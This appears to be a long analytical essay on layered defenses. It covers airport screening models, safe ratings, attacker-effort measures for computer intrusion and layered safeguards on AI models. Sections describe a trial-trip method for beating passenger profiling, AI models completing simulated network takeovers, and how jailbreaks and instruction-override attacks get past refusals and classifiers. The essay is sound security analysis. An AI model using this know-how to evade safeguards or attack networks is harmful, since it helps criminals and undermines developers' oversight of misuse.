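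RAND's examples are plausible mechanisms, and in the quoted passages RAND claims only that they "may" or "could" occur. Stewart and Mueller ask whether screeners really work less hard because behavior detection officers are around, but they have no measurements either. They argue that the answer hardly matters because halving or doubling the rates has little effect on the total.

Their own figures show that this depends on how many rates change together. If one cause, such as a staff shortage, halved the disruption rate of every layer before boarding, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 6.9 to 14.4 percent.

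### An attacker who selects the route

Stewart and Mueller also tested some adaptive attackers. One arrives at the airport without any agency having noticed the plot. Another has an accomplice who works at the airport and can bring the bomb in behind the checkpoint, as happened in an attack on a Somali airliner in 2016. They considered each separately, but their figures also show what would happen if an organization combined these advantages:

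| Attacker | Chance of destroying the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 7% |
| Nobody notices the plot before the airport | 12% |
| Accomplice works at the airport | 12% |
| Both | 20% |
| Both, and the bomb is certain to work | 31% |

They concluded that it is hard to imagine an adaptive terrorist dramatically improving the odds. That is fair for the attackers they modeled, but the value in the last row is more than four times that of the standard case.

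Most attacks fail even in the worst row of the table, and the combined figures may still exaggerate the danger because an attacker's advantages can conflict. An accomplice, for example, is one more person who might talk to the police. In Stewart and Mueller's example, terrorists trick an innocent traveler into carrying the bomb, which avoids the watch lists and raises the chance of success to about 11 percent. But the bomb then needs a timer or other trigger, which makes it less reliable and lowers the chance to about 9 percent.

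### Trial trips and passenger profiling

TSA's *Inside Look* compares the agency's security layers to "a very complex combination safe." A safe is much easier to open if its dials click, and an airport gives attackers similar feedback when it openly selects some passengers for a thorough search.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, applied this idea to the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system. The FAA had deployed the system in 1999. It compared information about ticket purchases with a secret profile of terrorists, then flagged the few percent of passengers on each flight with the highest scores. It also flagged some passengers at random. After September 11, flagged passengers could expect questions or a search, so they knew that the system had picked them. A terrorist group could exploit this in four steps:

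1. Send a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm.
2. If the system flags that member, try another.
3. Repeat the trips until one member consistently gets through without a flag.
4. Send that member on the real attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75 percent of armed attackers and ordinary screening catches 25 percent. If the airport chooses passengers at random, it catches

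0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent

If it chooses 2 percent at random and 6 percent by profile, but the group has found a member whom the profile never flags, it catches

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26 percent

Profiling is therefore worse than random selection whenever the profile has less than a 6 percent chance of flagging the attacker. The real scores were secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated several possible distributions, with 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of trial trips. Profiling did worse than random selection once the attacker had made about four trips without being flagged.

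The argument assumes that:

- a member's score stays roughly the same from one flight to the next
- the authorities will not arrest a member who is traveling unarmed
- the group has the patience, money and variety of members to keep trying

Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that terrorists already knew the method, citing a Newsweek report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights they later attacked. They supported the last assumption with the years of planning and the money behind those attacks, and with the varied backgrounds of recent suspects, including a young Californian who had fought for the Taliban. But in their simulation of a highly accurate profile, the system would flag roughly five out of six members on any one trip, so a small group might run out of people.

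Trial trips also help attackers only modestly compared with how much profiling can help the airport against attackers who make none. If the profile flags half of those attackers, the airport catches 51 percent of them. On these numbers, profiling is better overall as long as at least 12 percent of attackers skip the trial trips. But this comparison counts all attackers equally, and the groups that rehearse may be the most dangerous.

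Martonosi and Barnett replied that trial trips can sometimes protect the airport. Suppose that a lone terrorist has a 60 percent chance of a flag, and will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25 percent. An attack succeeds 15 percent of the time after a flag and 80 percent of the time without one. A terrorist who makes no trial trip attacks and succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.41

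A terrorist who makes a trial trip gives up if flagged, so the chance of a successful attack is only 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 percent.

This example works because the terrorist has nobody else to send. Martonosi and Barnett wrote that similar examples exist for groups, but with these particular numbers a second member is enough to reverse the result if the system flags each member independently:

| Members the group can send on trial trips | Success if flags are independent | Success if the system flags all members or none |
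|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 32% |

Martonosi and Barnett had themselves questioned the independence assumption, because intelligence agencies may recognize that members of a group are connected. This dependence, unusually, helps the defender. If one member's connections raise suspicion about all the others, the group gains nothing by testing them one at a time.

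Programs that give low-risk passengers lighter screening raise the same problem. Stewart and Mueller estimate that TSA's PreCheck program reduces the checkpoint's disruption rate for low-risk passengers by nearly 40 percent and increases it for high-risk ones by nearly 30 percent. If the rate was originally 25 percent, as they estimated earlier, an attacker who joined PreCheck would face a rate of about 15 percent instead of 32 percent. RAND found that such a program can still improve overall security even if some attackers get in, provided that many people join and the agency uses the saved staff time to screen everyone else better.

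Both sides of the profiling dispute agree that better basic screening would help more than a better profile. Nobody can avoid basic screening by finding out their profile score. In Martonosi and Barnett's tentative example, airport security stops 35 percent of attacks. Raising that to 40 percent would take either a 5-percentage-point improvement in basic screening or an increase of about 17 points in the chance that the profile flags a terrorist.

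### Deterrence

A layer that misses most attacks may still deter some attackers. Martonosi and Barnett calculated how much this could matter by assuming that the minimum chance of success terrorists require is anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. If security stops 40 percent of attempts instead of 35 percent, the overall chance of a successful attack falls from 52 to 42 percent. About half of that reduction comes from terrorists who no longer try. However, the range is a guess, and terrorists act on the chance of success they expect. News that testers got through 67 times in 70 may have encouraged some of them.

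Two cases suggest that attackers notice security. According to Chakrabarti and Strauss, Ahmed Ressam chose Los Angeles International Airport as the target of his planned millennium bombing because security had seemed lax when he flew through it in February 1999. Richard Reid flew on El Al, the Israeli airline, in the summer of 2001. Security staff searched everything he had and put an armed marshal in the next seat. That December he tried to blow up another airline's plane with a bomb in his shoe. The sequence fits displacement from a well-defended airline to an easier one, though nobody can be sure the search was why he chose a different airline.

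Stewart and Mueller note that nobody has tried to bomb an airliner leaving an American airport since 2001, and that none of 124 planned Islamist attacks in the United States targeted one. Strong deterrence could explain this, but so could few terrorists having wanted to attack airliners in the first place. Even if security does deter terrorists from attacking airliners, they might attack something else.

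GAO found in 2017 that TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its security layers. GAO recommended that TSA look for ways to measure deterrence, starting with air marshals, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

The value of air marshals depends heavily on whether they prevent attacks or divert them to other targets. Stewart and Mueller calculated that each dollar spent on marshals to disrupt bombings buys only two cents of benefit. But officials told GAO that deterring attacks is one of the marshals' main contributions. The service costs about $1.06 billion a year in Stewart and Mueller's figures, and a successful bombing would cost about $25 billion. Marshals would therefore pay for themselves if they deterred one otherwise successful bombing every 24 years, as long as the terrorists did not choose another target instead.

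## Measuring defenses by attacker effort and time

Covert tests show how often a defense fails, but the failure rate depends on how hard the testers try. Engineers can instead estimate the work factor, the effort, time or money an attacker must spend to defeat a defense. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder considered how well this idea from physical security would work for computers.

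Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all. A computer that tries a million per second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker, so they advised designers to compare the work factor with the attacker's resources.

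Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the calculation often fails for computers. If a program checks every request against a list of authorized users, an attacker can't get in by trial and error. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a programming mistake, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. A password that would take centuries to guess doesn't help if a programming mistake lets the attacker skip the login.

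Even when an attacker has to search for a combination, counting the possibilities can overstate the effort required. A typical safe lock has a dial with 100 marks and a combination of three numbers, which suggests a million possibilities. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, found that the real number can be as low as 22,330. The dial accepts numbers close to the right one, the mechanism rules out some final numbers, and manufacturers advise owners to avoid combinations that don't look random.

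### Ratings for safes

Safe manufacturers measure resistance by having experts break in. The American standard is UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), or UL 687. To earn the TL-30 rating, a safe's door and front face must withstand 30 minutes of attack. Testers may use hand tools, picking tools, electric drills, power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, according to a catalog from the manufacturer AmSec. In the strongest class UL (2009) lists, TXTL-60X6, testers may also use torches and explosives, and the rating covers all six sides.

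The tests give the attackers advantages. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, says the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. The safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-inch-square hole through it within the time limit.

The European standard, EN 1143-1, also takes account of the tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which calculates a score in resistance units for each attack:

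resistance = (minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient) + sum of basic values

- The tool coefficient is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes make detection more likely. It is 5 per minute for small hand tools, 10 for a powerful electric breaker and 15 for the heaviest tools that testers may use on a safe.
- The basic value is a fixed number for each tool, which represents the difficulty of obtaining it, transporting it and knowing how to use it.

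Suppose testers break through a safe wall in nine minutes with a 1,350-watt electric breaker. The breaker has a basic value of 25 and its chisel has a basic value of 4, so the score is

9 × 10 + 25 + 4 = 119

The grade depends on the lowest scores the testers can achieve:

| Grade of safe | Units required to make a hole about 125 mm wide | Units required for full access |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 50 |
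| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

A score of 119 is enough for the hole requirement at grade III but one unit short at grade IV.

The testers study drawings of the locks, bolts and reinforced areas, may make exploratory attacks, and then choose the method they expect to give the lowest score. The standard allows only two people to work at once and forbids some combinations, such as using two electric tools at the same time. A safe's grade is therefore based on something close to the worst case instead of an average over past burglaries.

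These ratings still don't give a guaranteed minimum or a realistic maximum for the time an attack takes. Blaze pointed out that a better tool could greatly reduce the time, while conditions at a real burglary are much worse than in a laboratory. Some government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced attack but may take an hour or more to open in the field.

The European test also excludes lock picking and manipulation, which a separate lock standard covers, but a burglar can choose to attack the lock instead of the wall. Blaze found that most commercial American safes had locks that a trained person could open without leaving evidence, by feeling small imperfections through the dial. Such a lock gives feedback, as Simon's clicking safe did. Locks in the better class, which have to resist an expert for at least 20 hours, were rare.

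Electronic locks can be even easier to open. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a researcher who opened Securam Prologic locks by exploiting a feature intended for locksmiths. The technique required no special hardware, and he believed people could use it to "get into almost any Securam Prologic lock in the world."

### Effort studies on computers

Several researchers have tried to find a comparable measure for computers. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues started from reliability engineering, where a typical measure is the average time until a component fails. Time is a poor measure of security because a weak system may survive for years if nobody attacks it. They suggested measuring the attacker's effort instead, so that an engineer could estimate the probability of a breach after a given amount of it. They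 called the work tentative and listed many open questions, including how to combine money, skill and hours in one measure.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) collected data for this approach in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*. They asked students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to attack a network of Unix computers on which the students had ordinary accounts, and to record the hours they worked. From the results, they proposed that attackers go through three phases:

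1. Learning, when breaches are rare because the attacker knows little.
2. Standard attacks, when the attacker uses known methods and breaches are much more common.
3. Innovative attacks, when the known methods have run out and the attacker has to invent new ones.

During the second phase, the working time between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, an attacker who has failed for ten hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. If the pattern holds, engineers can apply standard reliability formulas to attackers. But the students were insiders on one kind of system, so the experiment is weak evidence about professional criminals or defenses without known flaws.

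Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1999) measured the security of a whole network in *Experimenting with Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. They drew a graph in which each point was a set of access rights and each arrow was a way to gain more, such as guessing a colleague's password. They gave every arrow a success rate per unit of effort, then calculated the average effort an attacker needs to reach a chosen target, called the mean effort to security failure.

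For example, an arrow with a rate of 0.1 takes 10 units of effort on average. Two such arrows in sequence take 20. If an attacker can reach the target by either of two such arrows and their rates add, the average falls to 5.

Ortalo and colleagues monitored a large working system in this way for almost two years. Administrators can use the measure to see when a change on the network has made an attack easier. The absolute numbers mean less, because the researchers assigned the rates from a rough scale of difficulty instead of timing real attackers.

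McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, tried to predict how many days an attacker would need to compromise a system. In their model, an attacker who knows of a flaw needs about one day with a working exploit and about six days without one. An attacker who knows of no usable flaw has to wait for a new one. The model combines these times according to the number of known flaws and the attacker's skill.

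One case study used a model to estimate how long an attacker would need to compromise an industrial control system before and after security improvements. The improvements removed 86 percent of the known vulnerabilities but increased the estimated time by at most about 30 percent, because many of the removed flaws were not on the attacker's best route. The study shows that counting repaired flaws can mislead, but because its times came from a model, it does not show how long a real attack would take.

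The largest data set is from *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014), which analyzed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution fitted the data badly. A log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions much better, and a Pareto distribution best fitted the time until the first one. Both allow a few computers to last far longer than the rest, so an average can hide many quick intrusions. Computers also tended to be compromised faster after an earlier intrusion.

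Holm's results do not directly contradict the student experiment. He measured calendar time, which depends on how often anyone attacks, while Jonsson and Olovsson measured hours of work by people trying to break in. His data also omit undetected intrusions. Still, one experiment with students is not enough evidence for an engineer to assume that the times are exponentially distributed.

### Adding up the delays

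Suppose a company's payroll records are behind a remote-access login, an internal firewall and a database password, and each layer takes an attacker 20 hours to defeat. The total depends on how the attacker works:

| Method | Time to defeat all three layers |
|---|---|
| One attacker defeats each layer in turn | 60 hours |
| Three accomplices each work on one layer at the same time | 20 hours |
| One attacker spends 20 hours finding a flaw that all three share, then an hour exploiting it on each of the other two | 22 hours |
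| One attacker steals an administrator's password that opens all three, which takes 15 hours | 15 hours |

The times needed to break each layer add up only if the attacker has to finish one layer before starting the next and learns nothing that helps with later ones. Accomplices can work on different layers at the same time if they can study copies of them beforehand.

A single explosion can remove most of the work of breaking into a safe. In an optional test in the European standard, testers detonate a small charge inside the safe and then continue with tools. A grade IV safe needs 120 resistance units against attempts to make a hole in it when intact, but only 9 after the explosion. An owner therefore cannot calculate the total break-in time by adding the time for the explosive to the time for getting through undamaged steel.

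One advantage of adding times over multiplying miss rates is that average times can be added even when the times are dependent. If the three layers take an average of 20 hours each when attacked in that order, the total averages 60 hours whether or not the times are independent. But a defender also needs to know how often an attack is much faster than average.

Suppose the company checks its logs once a day and then needs 12 hours to shut an intruder out. It should stop anyone who leaves a trace in the logs within 36 hours, which looks safe against a 60-hour attack. The actual risk depends on how the attack times vary:

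| Attack times, all with an average total of 60 hours | Chance that the attack takes less than 36 hours |
|---|---|
| Always exactly 60 hours | 0% |
| Three layers in turn, with independent exponential times | 27% |
| One layer, with an exponential time | 45% |
| Half the attackers are experts who need 5 hours per layer, and half need 35 | 50% |

Three successive layers are better than one layer with the same average total delay, because an attacker is unlikely to get lucky on all three. This benefit disappears if the same skill makes every layer easy. The experts finish in 15 hours, so the 60-hour average, which includes slower attackers, overstates how long the defense delays experts.

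The work factor also includes work that the defender cannot see. If the attacker spends 50 of the 60 hours practicing on a copy of the company's software, the attack on the real network takes 10 hours. The company's response takes 12 hours, so it would be too late even if it checked the logs as soon as the attack began. Lohn's delay model also compares attack time with response time, and in the nuclear example only the delay after the critical detection point counted.

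Defenders may not notice the intrusion. Saltzer and Schroeder described an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the damage will alert the next person who uses the cabinet. They did not think designers of computer systems could rely on such evidence, because a clever intruder can erase the traces.

### Why ratings decay

A safe or a program that hasn't changed can still become easier to defeat because attackers reuse discoveries, their tools improve, and the cost of their work falls.

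Many safes contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack. Blaze noted that burglars can predict where the relockers are in mass-produced safes and avoid setting them off. The first burglar to work this out may need days, but anyone who learns the result can use it on every safe of that model. The best safes have relockers in random places, so knowledge of one safe helps less with the next.

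Ratings also need updating as new tools appear. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019), the revised European standard, added an optional test called T2 with a separate list of attack tools. A safe that passes has "T2" after its grade. The old grade is still correct for the old tools, but it may not apply to the new ones.

Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith (2010) found that software also becomes easier to attack as people get to know it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* examined up to a decade of vulnerability records for popular operating systems, servers and applications. For most releases, finding the first flaw took longer than finding the second after it. Clark and colleagues called the time before the first discovery the honeymoon. If a program started with a fixed number of equally obvious flaws, the gaps between discoveries should instead grow as its developers repaired them.

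"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" (Clark et al., 2010) found that the honeymoon, the time between a software release and the discovery of its first flaw, depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the software and much less on the quality of the code. Reusing old code made flaws appear faster, because attackers already knew it. The paper dates flaws by when they were disclosed, and attackers may have known about them earlier, so the honeymoon may have been shorter than the records suggest. Because of the honeymoon, the first months after a release are a poor basis for predicting the next few years.

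AI could reduce attackers' effort much more quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones." Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AI models have improved quickly on this task. Given 10 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

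Later models completed the whole attack:

| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first result (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 |

The first Mythos Preview result comes from Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, which also reports that the model averaged 22 steps. The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two newest figures come from AISI, which also reported that the newer Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

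Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is 26 to 88 percent for 6 successes in 10 and 7 to 65 percent for 3 in 10, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The change from completing less than a third of the steps to completing whole attacks is much stronger evidence of improvement, although part of it may come from larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved earlier models' scores by up to 59 percent, and an attacker needs no special skill to do that.

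A small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can also greatly raise its chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps are necessary and independent, a model that completes each one 96.3 percent of the time finishes the attack in 30 percent of attempts. At 98.4 percent per step, it finishes in 60 percent. Defenders who relied on the attack's length for protection could lose that protection quickly.

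These results do not show that a model could take over a typical company in the same way. The tests took place under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access provided, according to Computing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the simulations begin after the attacker has gained initial access, so they do not test the layers that should keep an intruder out. AISI also cautioned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure of capability.

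They do show that a rating in human hours can stay accurate but become much less useful to the defender. The simulated network might still take an expert 20 hours, but an attacker no longer has to be an expert or hire one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI's software-engineering capability doubles about every 4.2 months, and Help Net Security reports that AISI found its own cyber estimates consistent with that work. If the length of attack that models can complete doubled at that rate, then in about 13 months they could defeat a defense that takes eight times as long to break as any they can break now. The same problem affects estimates of the expert hours needed to defeat an AI model's own safeguards.

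Defenders can use the same models to increase the effort an attack takes again. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several of them to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Such fixes can close a route that an attacker has already worked to find, but they also make the old estimate of effort out of date, and someone has to attack the system again to produce a new one.

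## Layered safeguards against misuse of AI models

AI models that can take over a simulated company network could also help criminals attack real ones. Developers therefore add layers of safeguards meant to prevent their models from causing or assisting harm. They also use these safeguards against other kinds of misuse, especially requests for help with biological weapons.

### The layers

In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company describes these layers against people who would misuse it:

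| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests |
| System classifiers | Check for signs of misuse from outside the model |
| Activation classifiers | Look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity |
| Stricter limits on high-risk accounts | Make the model refuse a wider range of requests |
| Restricted access | Reserves the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers at first |
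| Offline detection and disruption | Finds abuse after the event and acts against it |

OpenAI also runs a rapid-response program, day and night, to investigate newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with a series of safeguards, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pledged to do something similar.

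Developers argue that with layered safeguards, someone who gets past the model's refusals still has to get past the classifiers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this some support, finding that protection against biological misuse had improved significantly on certain systems after several companies added layers and put more effort into finding and fixing weaknesses.

Extra layers also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt users who have done nothing wrong, including people defending their own networks.

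### What the layers share

Several of OpenAI's layers share dependencies. For example, refusals and activation classifiers both rely on Astra itself. If the model does not recognize a request as harmful, it may comply without producing the internal activity that the classifier detects.

OpenAI has used automated red-teaming, in which AI models generate attacks, both to train its models and to improve its classifiers. If these tools never produce a particular attack, both layers could be unprepared for it.

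An account's risk rating also affects two layers. For a high-risk account, the model refuses more requests and the monitoring systems use more context. If OpenAI has not identified a malicious customer as high-risk, both layers lack this extra protection.

The number of layers also depends on the request. AISI notes that a developer may build an extra monitor for only one kind of misuse, such as biology, which leaves other kinds much less protected. Even within one category, some models answered certain malicious requests without any attempt to trick them.

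All of these layers require the developer to run the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run a copy without the monitors and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer cannot repair that copy afterward. AISI found much less progress in protecting such models.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often report how many jailbreaks a model refuses. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

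The choice of test can explain part of such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks for biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly on it. Astra's score shows that old attacks work less well on the new model, but an adaptive adversary would design attacks against Astra. OpenAI sensibly had half of the prompts written by an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

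A high refusal rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has an 8.5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83 percent.

OpenAI's system card includes a second test that deals with this better by letting attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. If attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite unlike those it had trained on. Both tests leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the defense.

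Defenses can perform much better on fixed tests than on adaptive ones. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, cites a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defenses more than 90 percent of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. McKenzie and colleagues report that in a study by the research organization FAR.AI and AISI, attack success against a test pipeline rose from 0 to 71 percent once the researchers designed the attack for the pipeline's layers.

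A more capable model is not necessarily harder to misuse. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its safeguards seemed to matter much more.

### How long experts need

AISI also measures how much effort it takes to break safeguards by having its own experts attack them. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, and have found one in every system they have tested.

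| Test | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two systems released six months apart in 2024–2025 | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, later system | More than 7 hours |
| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |
| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 | Hours, in some cases |

In the biology comparison, the expert attacking the earlier system could use a weakness that was already public, while the expert attacking the later one had to develop something new, which took about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once developed, so measuring only the success rate of the finished attacks would have missed the improvement.

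The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

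These figures do not show a steady trend, because the tests covered different systems and kinds of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker said that recent models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from other providers took about five hours.

According to Patil, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time, withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming and let 4.4 percent of attacks through. The 3,000 hours are presumably a total for many people, so they are hard to compare with the seven hours an AISI expert needed. Ten testers who each spend 300 hours on the same ideas may learn little more than one of them would alone.

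Testers may also have advantages that criminals lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have some protections switched off, so they could work on one layer at a time. An outsider who sees only a refusal may not know which layer caused it.

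However, automation can make expert hours a poor measure of the resources an attacker needs, as it did for the simulated company network. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### From hours to risk

A developer that knows how long a bypass takes still has to decide whether that is long enough. One way to argue this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 AISI published an example for misuse safeguards. An argument of this kind can turn effort into risk in four steps:

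1. Have experts attack the safeguards, and estimate how much effort a bypass takes.
2. Estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, and what share of them have enough skill and patience to succeed.
3. Estimate how much the model's help would increase each person's chance of causing harm.
4. Multiply these numbers, and repeat the calculation when somebody finds a new bypass or the developer changes a layer.

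Suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and that its help would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If a bypass takes ten minutes, 60 percent of them manage it. If it takes seven hours, 2 percent do. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how the parts of the calculation interact:

| Situation | People who get help in a year | Extra successful attacks a year |
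|---|---|---|
| A bypass takes ten minutes | 600 | 0.06 |
| A bypass takes seven hours, and nobody shares one | 20 | 0.002 |
| Somebody publishes a seven-hour bypass, and the developer fixes it after 30 days | About 100 | 0.01 |
| The same, but the developer fixes it after two days | About 25 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows depend on the assumptions that people look for help evenly throughout the year and that everyone who does so before the fix uses the published bypass. One publication then multiplies the risk by five if the repair takes a month, but raises it by only about a quarter if the repair takes two days. A developer that measured expert hours but not its own response time would miss this difference.

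Steps 2 and 3 have the weakest inputs, because nobody has good data on how many people would persist for seven hours or what they would achieve afterward. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar jailbreak. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

Any such estimate also holds only for a limited time. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, so less careful developers will eventually be able to offer the same capability without strong safeguards. In its view, safeguards on the leading models can give society time to prepare, even if they cannot prevent all misuse.

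### The arithmetic of independence

Effort-based estimates avoid multiplying the layers' miss rates, but some recent work on AI safeguards still does so. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply what they call the arithmetic of independence to an AI assistant for insurance staff. The model refuses 60 percent of users' attempts to override its instructions, a classifier on its inputs stops 70 percent, and a filter on its outputs stops 50 percent. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

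0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

The book calls its rates illustrative. It repeats the calculation for other kinds of attack and adds two more layers, one that checks which documents a user may see and one that keeps untrusted documents away from the model that has access to tools:

| Attack | Model alone | With input and output classifiers | With all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tries to override the assistant's instructions | 40% | 6% | 6% |
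| A document contains instructions meant to do the same | 80% | 42% | 4.2% |
| A user tries to retrieve a forbidden document | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Separating the attacks, as the book does, shows that the model and both classifiers do nothing to protect forbidden documents. An attacker who can choose among these three attacks always succeeds against the first three layers, and succeeds 6 percent of the time against all five layers.

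But the calculation uses one fixed rate per layer in each row, so it doesn't account for an attacker who chooses among the attacks within a row. Some attempts to override the assistant's instructions will be much harder to stop than others.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail. The same input may fool layers built from the same family of models, and classifiers that handle the same language badly may miss the same attacks. An attacker might also get through the connection between the model that reads untrusted documents and the one that has access to tools, which would undo their separation. The book does not adjust its numbers for any of this. It reports that a simulation with 2,000 requests of each kind matched the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but the simulation uses the same assumed rates, so it can confirm the multiplication but cannot show that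 real layers fail independently.

The input classifier, the best of the three layers, misses 30 percent of users' attempts to override the instructions. The joint miss rate could therefore be anything up to 30 percent, compared with 6 percent if the layers fail independently. If one attempt in ten gets past all three layers for a shared reason, the layers fail independently on the rest, and each layer's overall miss rate stays the same, the joint rate is about 13 percent.

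False alarms also add up across layers. With both classifiers, the assistant wrongly blocks 4.9 percent of legitimate requests. Patil calculates that seven layers, each able to block a request independently, would wrongly block 7.8 percent, and so has some of them only flag requests.

### CivicShield's correlation adjustment

Patil does try to correct for dependence. CivicShield has seven layers, and Patil estimates how often one family of attacks would get past the four that are relevant to it:

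- Semantic firewall, which judges the meaning of messages: 30 percent
- State machine, which tracks risk over a whole conversation: 15 percent
- Anomaly detector: 20 percent
- Human reviewers: 5 percent

Multiplying these gives 0.045 percent. Patil then adjusts the result with a correlation factor ρ, which runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for completely correlated ones:

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

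The worst layer is presumably the one that lets most attacks through, the semantic firewall. The results in Patil's table do not match the formula:

| ρ | Patil's table | Formula with the worst layer (30%) | Formula with the best layer (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | Not given | 30% | 5% |

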